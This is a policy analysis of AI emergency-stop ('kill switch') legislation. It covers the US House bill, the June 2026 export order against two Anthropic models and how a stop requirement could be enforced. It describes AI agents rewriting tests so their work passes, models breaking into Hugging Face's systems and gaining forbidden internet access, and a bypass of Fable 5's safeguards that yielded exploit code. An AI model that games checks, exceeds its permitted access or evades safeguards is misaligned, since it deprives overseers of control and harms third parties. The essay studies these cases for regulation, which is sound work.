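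A more honest law would let the Secretary act on a credible risk and require stronger evidence for harsher and longer measures. Suppose a model might cause $10 billion of damage, and that slowing it would cost its customers $5 million a day and shutting it down $200 million a day. If the measure would prevent all the damage, slowing the model for a day is worthwhile when the chance of that damage is above 1 in 2,000. A one-day shutdown is worthwhile above 1 in 50, and a seven-day shutdown, the longest a company might wait for an answer to its petition, above about 1 in 7. Officials won't have such exact figures, but a law could still allow a day's slowdown on a well-founded suspicion and require much stronger evidence for a week's shutdown.

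### How much "loss of control" covers

The bill defines "loss of control" as an AI system pursuing an unintended goal outside testing, even if its owners can still stop it. It lists four examples, two of which are the system subverting a monitoring mechanism and gaining access to its own weights without permission. Because the word "including" introduces the list, other behavior can also meet the definition.

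A programmer might tell a coding agent to fix a program until it passes its tests, and the agent might rewrite the tests instead. This is arguably a loss-of-control scenario because the agent pursued a goal nobody intended, although the programmer can undo the damage in a minute. If an AI company's agents carry out ten million tasks a day and one in 100,000 ends like this, the company has 100 incidents a day to report. The company would either overwhelm the agency with reports or adopt its own narrower definition, and the agency might then miss the few incidents that mattered.

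Ordinary mistakes are harder to classify. An AI system that misreads a gauge and sets the water pressure too high has pursued the right goal badly, so it should fall outside the definition. But one of the listed examples is behaving contrary to an instruction in a context relating to critical infrastructure, whatever the reason. A Secretary could use that example to cover the mistake.

The Secretary's response would have to be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident, so a rewritten test could hardly justify a national shutdown. This requirement limits the Secretary's power, but the Secretary would be the first to decide whether a response is proportionate, and a court would consider the question only later.

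The bill directs the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to update only the definitions of covered companies and covered technology, so Congress would probably have to narrow the definition of a security incident. Congress could add a condition that either the unintended goal creates a substantial risk of the deaths or damage the bill already specifies, or the system continues after somebody has tried to stop it. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* reported that the agency would decide which companies, models and security incidents the bill covers. If so, the agency could narrow the definition itself.

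### The Hugging Face incident

The sponsors cited the Hugging Face incident as a reason for the bill when they announced it on 23 July. The text dates from 13 July, three days before the break-in became public, so the drafters weren't responding to it, but the incident is still a good test of their definitions. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face's systems during an internal evaluation of their hacking abilities, for which it had reduced their safeguards. By OpenAI's later account, a research model that it never meant to release was mainly responsible, though GPT-5.6 Sol, a model already on the market, also took part. The models compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure as well.

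Hugging Face found unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and to several credentials. It found no evidence of tampering with the public models and datasets on its platform. Nobody died, and on the evidence published so far the damage is far below $100 million. If the incident counts at all, it probably counts as a loss of control.

Even that is debatable, because the definition depends on the model's goals. Lieu (2026), in *AI is already too powerful*, wrote as a warning that the model was not malicious and was "just trying to finish its homework". If it was pursuing the task it had been given, a company could argue that only its methods were unintended. OpenAI has since reported that some of the agents stopped working on their own tasks and began seeking access and information for the group, which fits the definition much better. The argument still shows that the definition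 should cover forbidden methods as well as unintended goals.

The exclusion for testing is a bigger obstacle. A covered incident must happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means attacking one's own system to find its weaknesses. Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models* concluded that an identical event would not appear to trigger the emergency power. Broadband Breakfast raised the same problem and added that the bill covers systems offered to third parties, whereas one of these models was unreleased, but the bill would probably cover a qualifying company's unreleased models too.

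The government could argue that the models left the test when they left OpenAI's network, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment and OpenAI did not control Hugging Face's live systems. But the bill does not define "other structured testing" or require it to take place in a controlled environment, so OpenAI could reply that the exclusion covered the whole evaluation. The wording probably favors OpenAI, though common sense favors the government. It is unclear which reading a court would accept, and this should be settled before an emergency.

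The exclusion is justified because developers test models to provoke bad behaviour, and they would test less if every success could bring a federal order. Congress could still protect testing by excluding only conduct that stays inside the test environment. The exclusion should end once a model reaches anyone else's systems, or parts of the company's own network that the test was not meant to include.

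An order would probably also have come too late. The break-in at Hugging Face was under way by 11 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI received the alert that led it to its own models on 19 July, began stopping the evaluations that day and connected them to the break-in on 20 July. By then Hugging Face had stopped the activity on its own systems. OpenAI later deactivated and encrypted the research model and restricted researchers' access to it. Before the public knew whose models were responsible, the two companies had done most of what the Secretary could have ordered.

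The reporting duty might have helped more. According to OpenAI, an internal team saw agents gaining forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who dealt with a related security incident in early July did not understand its significance. The earlier behaviour arose in training runs, which may not count as "structured testing". If it was a covered incident, and if the team's knowledge counted as the company's, OpenAI would have owed the government a report by about mid-June, roughly a month before the break-in. Even if officials had done nothing with it, somebody at OpenAI would have had to write down what had happened and explain why it did or didn't matter.

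### The case for a federal power

Lieu argues that emergencies are "the wrong time to invent procedure". After the Commerce Department used export law to restrict two Anthropic models in June, he objected that officials had no options between doing nothing and a worldwide shutdown. He compares his bill with the powers of agencies that take contaminated food, hazardous toys and defective cars off the market.

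The comparison with car recalls supports a broader bill than the one Lieu introduced. A car regulator can order a recall because a defect is dangerous, even before it has killed ten people. Car owners keep driving while they wait for a repair, whereas a model can stop for all its users at once, so an AI order needs better safeguards than a recall. Lieu promises that the government would restrict a model first and shut it down only as a last resort. The bill requires a proportionate response but does not require officials to try milder measures first.

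His supporters emphasise different parts of the bill. Connor Leahy of ControlAI, which campaigns on the risk of human extinction from AI, wants the government to be able to shut down systems that threaten national security, and regards the bill as only a first step. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI stresses that no law guarantees developers can stop their own models. Mark Beall of The AI Policy Network argues that developers who can control their agents will win customers and enter riskier markets sooner. If he is right, companies already have a commercial reason to build brakes, and the law is needed mainly for those that don't recognise it.

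Both the sponsors and Leahy point to public support, based on an AI Policy Institute poll in which 86 per cent of voters supported requiring a guaranteed shutdown capability. As Lieu's office describes it, the question was about requiring a brake. Voters may well feel differently about giving the Secretary of Homeland Security the power to use it.

### Could a government misuse the power?

Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) reported that other governments were growing wary of Washington's apparent control over AI models used around the world. The day before the bill's introduction, Reuters reported that Secretary of State Marco Rubio wanted American diplomats to push back on talk of a "kill switch" on US technology. A European hospital that relied on an American model would have no more right to challenge a stop order than an American hospital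 would.

Domestically, the danger is that a Secretary could use this power to punish a company for its politics. The Secretary is a political appointee, and almost any large developer will have had some incident that fits the loose definition of lost control. The Secretary could cite that incident, and the model would stay off while the company contested the order. The duty to consult two other officials is a weak safeguard, because the same president appoints them and the Secretary doesn't need their agreement.

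An order could also target a customer. The bill would require companies to be able to suspend any account that the Secretary identifies as at risk of violating the law or the product's terms of service, and an emergency order may include such a suspension. In principle, a government could use this power against a newspaper or a campaign group. The government would still have to find a covered incident and defend the order as proportionate, but the customer would depend on the company to contest the order.

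Secrecy makes these abuses harder to detect. The Secretary would have to report each order to Congress but would not have to publish the evidence or give the company written reasons. Under the bill, freedom of information laws also would not apply to the nonpublic information that companies submit. This exemption protects trade secrets and details of security flaws, but a published summary could leave those out.

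The best reply to the critics is that the government already has a cruder version of this power. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein's argument that the United States has enormous power over the most advanced AI but no coherent legal framework for when to use it. The bill would add a list of triggers, a requirement of proportionality and a route to court, but it would not repeal the export powers that the Commerce Department used in June. An official who disliked the new conditions could still try to use those powers instead.

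Lisa Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, published by the legal website Lawfare, call it "dangerously unclear" who would order a stop, what it would shut off and when it would be justified. The House bill settles who decides but is vaguer about what stops, because it does not clearly limit an order to the model involved in the incident or separate public use from research inside the company. It is vaguest about when an order is justified, the part most open to abuse.

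### Rival bills and the position in December 2026

The AI Emergency Button Act from Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, would require a kill switch in any advanced AI model sold in the United States but let the company, rather than the government, decide when to use it, according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Leaving the decision with the company removes most of the danger of political abuse, but it doesn't help when a company refuses to stop or has more to lose from stopping than from continuing.

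On 16 September Kennedy asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any senator can block. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, blocked it. He asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions, and proposed a bipartisan committee to study the risks first. Kennedy rejected the committee as a further delay. The next day Paul said it would be "crazy" to regulate a whole industry in one day on the Senate floor, as WFMD's *Rand Paul clashes with fellow Republican over AI ‘kill switch’* (2026) reported.

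Paul's objection is weaker against the House bill, whose cost and revenue thresholds exclude nearly every company. A doctor would not have to build a stop mechanism. But prescription software that relied on a covered model would stop working when the model was stopped, so Paul was right to worry about effects throughout the economy.

Senator Bernie Sanders would intervene much earlier. His bill of 23 September would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). A ban doesn't depend on a brake working against a system more capable than the people trying to stop it. But it wouldn't deal with a fault in the models companies sell today, so a country with such a ban would still need brakes.

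In the House, the main alternative is the FRONTIER Act, from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan. As introduced, it would stop states from adding new obligations on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, according to Broadband Breakfast. In November Trahan outlined a version that would keep more protective state laws. Lieu says he would reject a bill that treats federal standards as a ceiling, so the two camps disagree about state regulation as well as emergency powers.

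None of these bills had become law by early December. Before Kennedy's attempt, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that senators in both parties expected no AI legislation to move, and Kennedy said that his caucus had "no appetite" for it. Lieu has pressed for passage this year since at least August (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026), but his bill was still in committee at the end of November. It will lapse when this Congress ends in early January unless both chambers pass it first. Lieu could then reintroduce it in the next House, where Democrats will have a majority and he will hold the party's fourth-ranking post.

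## The US order that took two Anthropic models offline in June 2026

Nearly six weeks before Lieu and Moran introduced their bill, the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models. It had no law designed for the purpose, so the Commerce Department used export controls, which govern what American companies may send abroad. This was the closest thing yet to a real test of a government-ordered stop.

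### From release to restoration

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards against misuse, especially hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to members of Project Glasswing, its programme for organisations that defend computer systems. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon researchers found a way past Fable's safeguards. The model then identified several software vulnerabilities and produced code showing how to exploit one of them.

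Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the matter with senior officials on Thursday 11 June. At 5:21 p.m. the next day, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Anthropic had to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, "until further notice", or face civil and criminal penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report. The ban covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone within hours.

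| Date | Event | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models | The public | Selected Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | Commerce sends its letter | No customers | No customers |
| 26 June | Commerce exempts listed organisations | No customers | Listed organisations, including their foreign staff |
| 30 June | Commerce lifts the controls | The public, from 1 July | A set of US organisations, with talks continuing on other partners |

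The government took about a day to decide and Anthropic took a few hours to comply, but Fable, which had been on sale for three days, stayed offline for more than 18. The stop was fast because the model's weights had never left servers that Anthropic and its cloud partners controlled. A similar order could not have recalled an open-weight model that people had already downloaded. Anthropic also cooperated, and nothing suggests that the models interfered with the shutdown, so the episode doesn't show how to stop an unwilling company or a system that interferes with its brake.

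Restoring access took longer partly because nobody had published criteria for it. In the second letter, Lutnick cited "significant progress" but reserved the right to change the list of approved organisations at any time (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). A hospital deciding whether to wait for Fable or switch models could not have learned from either letter what Anthropic still had to do.

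### Why a letter was enough

When a US agency wants to regulate a new technology, it normally publishes a proposed rule, invites comments and explains its final decision, which can take many months. Export law lets the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security skip these steps by sending a single company what lawyers call an "is informed" letter. The letter tells the company that it needs a licence for particular exports, and the requirement applies immediately. The law firm HSF Kramer notes that the bureau has sent such letters to Nvidia about products bound for China.

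The shortcut is useful in an emergency, when publishing a proposal would tell an adversary what to target. But other developers can't read a confidential letter to learn which of their own models might be next, and the public can't point out mistakes in it.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm briefing, identifies two legal grounds in the letter. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets Commerce impose interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation covers exports that might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave Commerce some factual basis for that concern, but it found no precedent for using these grounds against all foreigners worldwide.

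Four members of the House, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether he had followed the interagency and public notice process that the 2018 act requires for emerging technologies. The Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026) contains 12 questions on the order's authority, its evidence and the conditions for lifting it. Lieu signed the letter.

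### Is using a hosted model an export?

Commerce might have been controlling the model's weights, its answers or all access to it. Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that the weights fit export law best, because anyone who obtains them can run a copy. But customers of a hosted model never receive the weights, so a control on weights alone would have left the public service running. It would mainly have affected Anthropic's foreign employees, and would have made the safeguards harder to repair if some of those employees were needed for the work.

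Commerce could also argue that it was controlling the model's answers. The regulations define technology to include information necessary to develop or use other controlled items, so an answer that helped someone build a hacking tool might count as technology. That would be a good reason to block such answers, but it would justify banning every foreign user only if Anthropic's filters couldn't be trusted to block those answers, which was the point in dispute.

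The broadest reading is that access to the model is itself an export, even if the user only asks for a recipe. Commerce had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export if it transferred no technology or source code. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would have been largely unnecessary if the controls already covered it.

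Commerce's best reply is probably that access lets a foreign laboratory copy much of a model's ability through distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* responds by comparing chatbots to ordinary software. Export rules treat showing source code, which programmers can read, to a foreigner in the United States as an export. They exclude object code, the version a computer runs, even though an expert can reconstruct source code from it with a lot of work. If that possibility doesn't make sharing object code an export, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make access to a chatbot one.

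The critics seem to have the better legal argument, but Anthropic negotiated instead of suing. One of its customers, the legal technology company Legion LegalTech, sued on 23 June, arguing that the order exceeded the government's powers. The government lifted the controls a week later, before a court could have been expected to decide the case. The next company to receive such a letter will have to choose, probably within hours, between obeying it and risking criminal penalties to test the critics' argument.

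### Two accounts of the danger

David Sacks, a White House AI adviser, gave the government's account the day after the order. He said that a trusted partner of both sides had demonstrated a way past Fable's safeguards, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. According to Rozenshtein, Sacks described the result as making a cyber weapon operable. Senior officials called the order a last resort after hours of asking the company to work with them, according to *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026). The news site Semafor also reported a suspicion that a group linked to China had already used the same bypass, but it could not establish what evidence the government had, and Anthropic said officials never raised the suspicion.

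Anthropic replied that evening, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), that it had received only verbal evidence. It said the demonstration had revealed a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without any bypass. A person familiar with the company told Fortune that Anthropic had 90 minutes to withdraw Fable and had heard nothing earlier about a national security threat.

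That last claim does not fit well with reports that Amodei spent several calls arguing that the bypass was narrow. He must have known what worried the officials, although they may not have told him it was grounds for a ban.

The published evidence about what the bypass produced favours Anthropic. The company later reported that all eight other models it tried could reproduce the demonstration of how to exploit the vulnerability. They included Anthropic's own smaller model Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but Katie Moussouris, a security expert whom it asked to assess the research, also concluded that the controls harmed American cybersecurity, according to the think tank CEPA. Lutnick's letter contained no findings that outsiders could compare with theirs.

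The government had a stronger argument than what the bypass had produced, namely that a small failure of the safeguards might be a sign that a large one is possible. By Anthropic's own account, the underlying model finds and exploits vulnerabilities better than any other model and nearly every human expert. Only the safeguards keep that ability from the public.

Anthropic says it deliberately set its filters to block many requests that were probably harmless, so someone could get past the outer edge of the filters without reaching anything dangerous. It says thousands of hours of testing before release found no method that unlocked a wide range of hacking abilities. It also reports that the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If that is right, the order is harder to defend, because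 the department had testers who could have checked the warning before the whole model went offline.

An obvious first check would have been to compare the models with others. If nine in ten attackers can switch to another product, withdrawing one model prevents about a tenth of the harm, while every honest customer loses access to it. Officials could have asked for tighter filters while they ran the comparison.

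Anthropic's eventual remedy was to train a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time and passes blocked requests to an older model, Opus 4.8. The rest of the service keeps running, but the filter also blocks more harmless requests from programmers.

### Who lost access

Anthropic described Fable as deployed to hundreds of millions of people, but it had been available for only three days, so few of them could have built much on it. The company's other models stayed online, and most customers could go back to those. The same order against a model that businesses had used for a year would have done far more damage.

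Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued the US government, saying that Fable was integral to building and operating its platform and that it had a contractual right to use the model, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). Legion also has employees in Canada. A contract with Anthropic was little help, because the US order had cut off access.

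People who protect computer systems also lost a tool. Bracy's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* describes an open letter in which nearly 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the order. They wrote that Anthropic's models were "quite good at finding flaws" but not uniquely good, and that Chinese models anyone could download were only months behind. More than 120 people eventually signed, according to PYMNTS's *Cybersecurity Experts Ask Feds to Lift Restrictions on Mythos*.

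The letter's argument is somewhat in tension with itself. If other models are nearly as good, defenders lost little by switching to them for a few weeks, just as attackers would have. Glasswing members probably lost more, because they had Mythos with fewer restrictions and could not easily replace it.

Foreign governments had no say in the decision. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) recounts that the EU negotiated for weeks to obtain Mythos, received an offer in early June and lost it days later. The EU's cybersecurity agency began testing Mythos 5 only in September, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. The British MP Al Carns said that UK hospitals had been piloting the most advanced model on the planet until a foreign government switched it off.

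Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) point out in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* that Z.ai, a Chinese rival, released a downloadable model the day after the order and advertised access without borders. Training a model takes longer than a day, so the order could have influenced the advertising but not the model itself. They also argue that a ban on foreign nationals locks most engineers at American laboratories out of their own models, because up to 70 per cent of technical staff are foreign-born. This overstates the effect, because many foreign-born engineers are US citizens or permanent residents, whom the order did not cover.

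Anthropic has not published a figure for the cost. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reports that the company lists the June order among the business risks in its share prospectus and warns that similar actions could follow.

### A brake that could not separate users

The order distinguished people by nationality because export law does. The danger Commerce described was misuse for hacking, which nationality predicts poorly. Suppose a model has a million users, ten of them attackers, and half the attackers are American. A perfect nationality check would cut off every harmless foreigner and still leave five attackers online. Anthropic had no such check, so it had to cut off everyone.

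Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy to allow it to collect data on citizenship and nationality, according to HSF Kramer. That could make a future order of this kind less disruptive for Americans, but the company would have to collect sensitive information from many people, and a determined attacker could still use an American's account.

The second letter's list of approved organisations was a better method. Anthropic knows which organisations hold its accounts, so it can enforce a list without asking each employee for a passport. If Commerce had begun with a list of hospitals, utilities and security firms that could keep using the models, the first two weeks would have been much less disruptive. Account-level brakes make such exemptions possible, but the order must be written to use them.

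### Similar models, different treatment

An administration official told Axios that other models on the market had not reached Mythos's level of capability, and that any future model that did would have to go through the government before release. The official gave no measurement that other developers could use to tell whether this rule covered their models. OpenAI, by contrast, faced no public ban over GPT-5.6, which it released to a short list of approved partners at the government's request on the day Commerce partly relaxed its order.

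Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, distinguishes two standards the government might have been applying. The first restricts a model only if the model gives an adversary something new. The second restricts any model with a dangerous ability, even if rival products already have it. The second is easier to administer, and its supporters can argue that nobody can take back an ability once it has spread.

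That argument is strong for weights, which people can keep copying indefinitely, but weaker for a hosted model, which the developer can still withdraw later. The first standard makes more sense for hosted models, except when attackers are already causing serious damage and officials have no time to compare.

Without a standard, it is also impossible to judge the motives behind the order. Earlier in 2026 the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the military use its models for every lawful purpose, and the two were still in court. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June order, while Sacks denied that it had any connection to the earlier dispute. He may be right, but people would not have to rely on his word if Commerce had published its criteria in advance.

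Anthropic is drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to rate how serious a bypass is. It would consider how far the bypass takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it allows, how little work it needs and how easily others could find it. On Anthropic's evidence, the June finding would score low on the first measure. A shared scale would help officials and companies debate severity using the same criteria, but developers should not be the only ones assigning scores.

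### Amodei's proposal

Days before the letter arrived, Amodei had asked for the government to have this kind of power. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed that qualified outsiders test every model above a computing threshold for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. If the tests indicated unacceptable risks, the government could block or deter the model's deployment. It could not use the power for other purposes, and the law would have to protect companies against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". Amodei compared the arrangement to aircraft regulation and said the government should be able to reverse a release as well as prevent one.

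The June order concerned one of his four risks but lacked both of his safeguards. The warning came from Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and sells it computing power but also competes with it. Amazon may have been right to report what it found, but an independent tester's findings would have been a better basis for the decision, because the tester would have had no stake in whether Fable stayed on sale.

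Amodei's plan works best before release, when a tester has weeks. In June the alarm came two days after release, and officials wanted an answer by the following evening. A law based on his proposal would need an emergency version. Officials could restrict the ability in question immediately, and an outside tester would have perhaps 72 hours to repeat the finding on that model and its main competitors. The restriction would end automatically if the tester found nothing new.

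## Enforcing the requirement

Compliance with the June order was easy to check. The Commerce Department knew which company to write to, Anthropic obeyed, and any customer could see that the models were gone. An ongoing duty to maintain a brake is harder to enforce, because nothing visible happens when a company neglects that duty. A regulator has to find the systems, check their tiers, get proof that the brakes work, notice when one stops working, and make neglect more expensive than compliance.

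### Finding the systems

AI may be harder to inspect than an elevator, because even the company that bought a product may not know it contains AI. On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairs of the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China published a joint report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They found that such use is already widespread and that much of it is hard to track (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026).

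The committees also drew on classified briefings and public research, but they took documents from only three companies. That is too few to show how common the use of Chinese models is, though the cases do show why it is hard to track. According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models, one of which helps with about 80,000 exchanges a day between the company and its guests and hosts. The delivery company DoorDash had deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run. Neither company had paid or signed a contract with a Chinese developer, so a regulator would not have found this use by searching for purchases.

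The third company, Anysphere, makes the coding tool Cursor. It built its flagship model, Composer 2, on a base model from Moonshot and sold the result under its own name. The public learned of this only after an independent developer identified the base model.

None of these products runs a power grid, but a vendor of control software could do the same. The chairs propose an "AI bill of materials", which would list the models inside a product and where they came from. To support a brake requirement, the list should also include who can stop each component, how to reach them at night and when they last tested the stop. A supplier may still leave a model out, perhaps because its own supplier renamed it.

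Inspectors can also find AI systems that no supplier listed by asking the staff of each control room which accounts can send commands to its equipment. A country has far fewer control rooms to check than software products.

The AI Kill Switch Act doesn't require companies to register. That matters little while its thresholds cover only a handful of well-known developers, but it would matter more if the Secretary of Homeland Security lowered them.

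### Why providers choose the lower tier

When a provider classifies its own product, it has a reason to choose the lower tier. The lower tier saves it the cost of the brake, the documentation and the delay before sale, while much of the harm from a mistake would fall on other people. If the rules can be read two ways, even an honest provider's lawyers will look for the reading that keeps the product out of the higher tier. A provider that chooses the stricter reading may then lose orders to a cheaper rival that didn't.

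When providers classify their own products, self-interest skews errors toward leaving products out of the high-risk tier. If neutral assessors would put 50 of 100 borderline products in that tier, providers may put almost none there.

The Digital Omnibus gave more weight to the provider's own description of a system. Its agreed text, the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), makes a system's safety function depend on its purpose "as determined by the provider". The provider is also the first to apply the failure test.

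Under the same text, providers that rely on the exception for minor tasks must document their assessment, show it to national authorities on request and register the system in an EU database. This gives inspectors a useful list of companies that judged their own systems exempt, so they can check those assessments for mistakes.

However, a provider that decides its product is not a safety component doesn't need the exception, so it doesn't have to make this entry. Providers of infrastructure software are more likely to avoid the requirement this way than by claiming the exception, so the register will be least complete where a missing brake could do the most damage. A better rule would require a one-page entry for any AI system that can send commands to designated critical infrastructure or advise the staff who run it. The provider would state which tier it had chosen and why. Rivals could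 read the non-confidential part and complain, and they have the knowledge and motive to do so.

### Proving that the brake works

An outside audit means the regulator doesn't have to rely on the company's word, but an auditor chosen and paid by the company has an incentive to be lenient so that it is hired again. The regulator could instead assign auditors from an approved list and collect the fee from the company itself.

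Qualified auditors may also be scarce. The Council of the European Union acknowledges that member states were late setting up their conformity assessment systems. As a stopgap, the agreed text lets bodies that already inspect certain regulated products assess the high-risk AI in them for 18 months, under certain conditions. An inspector of pressure equipment may know little about machine learning, but knowledge of valves is probably more useful for assessing a relay that disconnects the AI from a valve.

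Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, has objected that auditing Chinese models "produces limited assurances" because their weights may contain hidden backdoors, according to Semafor's *Republican urges Trump administration to ban Chinese AI for contractors*. He is right that nobody can inspect billions of weights and rule out every hidden behaviour. But the objection is much weaker against auditing a brake, because the auditor only needs to check whether the pumps stop responding to the model when staff disconnect it.

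A company that knows when an audit is coming can check the switch beforehand and put its best engineers on duty. An unannounced test at 3 a.m. would better show how ready the company normally is, but on a live power grid it could cause the blackout that the brake is meant to prevent. The operator could give the regulator a list of times when a live test is safe, and an inspector could arrive unannounced at any of them. At other times, the inspector could ask the night shift to carry out the handover in a simulator.

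A brake can stop working between tests because of a software update, an expired password or the departure of the one engineer who understood it. The operator's records should therefore show when someone ordered each stop and when the equipment last carried out a command from the AI. The second timestamp should come from the equipment, not the AI.

Employees are another source of information about lapses. At OpenAI, an internal team had seen agents gaining forbidden internet access weeks before the Hugging Face break-in. A confidential line to the regulator gives people in that position a way to report their concerns outside the company. Without such sources, a regulator often learns of a lapse only after an accident. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported in November that the European Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. Questions asked after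 an incident may improve later brakes but cannot prevent that incident.

### When a fine deters

A company that cares only about money will comply if:

chance of detection × fine > saving from non-compliance

Suppose a vendor saves $3 million a year by wrongly leaving its grid software out of the top tier. The regulator oversees 2,000 products and can inspect 100 a year. If it chooses them at random, the vendor has a 5 per cent chance of being inspected each year. The fine must exceed $60 million to outweigh the saving, because 0.05 × $60 million = $3 million.

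Inspectors could use the one-page register entries to help narrow the 2,000 products to 400 doubtful ones. If the vendor's product is among those 400, the same 100 inspections give a 25 per cent chance of catching it.

| Inspections in a year | Chance of detection | Fine must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 100, chosen at random from 2,000 products | 5% | $60 million |
| 300, chosen at random from 2,000 products | 15% | $20 million |
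| 100, chosen from 400 doubtful products | 25% | $12 million |
| 300, chosen from 400 doubtful products | 75% | $4 million |

In this example, a good register helps more than tripling the number of inspectors. The figures assume that an inspection always reveals the misclassification. If inspections reveal it only half the time, every fine in the table has to double.

Raising fines is cheaper than inspecting more, but it adds no deterrence once a fine would take everything a company has. A vendor worth $10 million, for example, can't pay $60 million. Courts and officials may also hesitate to ruin a company over a paperwork error that hurt nobody, and companies will expect this. However, a vendor that is caught may lose customers and will have to build the brake anyway, so being caught costs it more than the fine.

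The main weakness of the US House of Representatives bill is in detecting violations. It lets the Secretary investigate and subpoena documents, but it requires an audit only after an emergency order, by which time a faulty brake may already have failed. The size of the fine is a lesser concern, since the ordinary penalty of up to $2 million a day could pass $60 million in a little over a month.

The bill also gives companies a reason not to test their brakes, because its 30-day grace period for technical defects doesn't begin until a defect is discovered. Congress could fix this by requiring regular tests and starting the 30 days on the date when a required test would have revealed the fault.

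A regulator that could afford only two of these measures should probably choose registration and unannounced tests. Audits are better at finding design faults, but they are expensive and the company can prepare for them. Penalties are necessary but achieve little when the chance of detection is close to zero.

### Dividing the brake among suppliers

A system built from several companies' parts can fail even when every company has passed its own test. Imagine a water utility whose pumps take their settings from a controller made by one firm. An AI agent from a second firm operates the controller, using a model from a third. When something goes wrong, the third firm stops its model and the second halts its agent. But the controller is designed to keep the last setting it received, which was full pressure, so the pipes burst even though all three companies did what they promised.

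A law could prevent this by giving each company a specific part of the brake and making one of them responsible for the whole.

| Company | Its part of the brake | How it proves it |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Stop serving one deployment without stopping the rest, and signal that the stop is for safety | Timed test with the agent vendor |
| Agent vendor | Halt the agent, cancel its queued tasks and withdraw its logins | Record of the last command the agent sent |
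| Equipment maker | Provide a local switch that blocks AI commands and moves the equipment to a preset safe setting | Factory test for each type of controller |
| Operator | Choose the safe setting, train staff to take over and make sure the parts work together | Full test on site |

The equipment maker's part should work even if the others fail. If the brake needs all three suppliers' parts and each works 99 times in 100, it works about 97 times in 100 (0.99³ ≈ 0.97), assuming independent failures. If the equipment maker's local switch is enough by itself, the pumps stop taking the AI's commands 99 times in 100, whatever the other companies do. The other parts are still useful for recalling tasks the agent has sent elsewhere.

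Only the operator can test the complete brake, because only the operator has the pumps. But a small utility is unlikely to persuade a global AI developer to join a test, so the law should impose duties directly on suppliers and not leave everything to contracts.

Supervision can be split in the same way. Under the EU's agreed text, the Commission alone supervises general-purpose models. Its AI Office also supervises systems built on such a model if the same company or group of companies made both. National authorities supervise most other systems, as well as some that would otherwise go to the AI Office, notably in sectors that have their own supervisor. In the waterworks example, the Commission would supervise the model and a national authority would supervise the agent. The authority responsible for the waterworks should lead any joint test, since it would have to deal with the consequences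 if the test went wrong.

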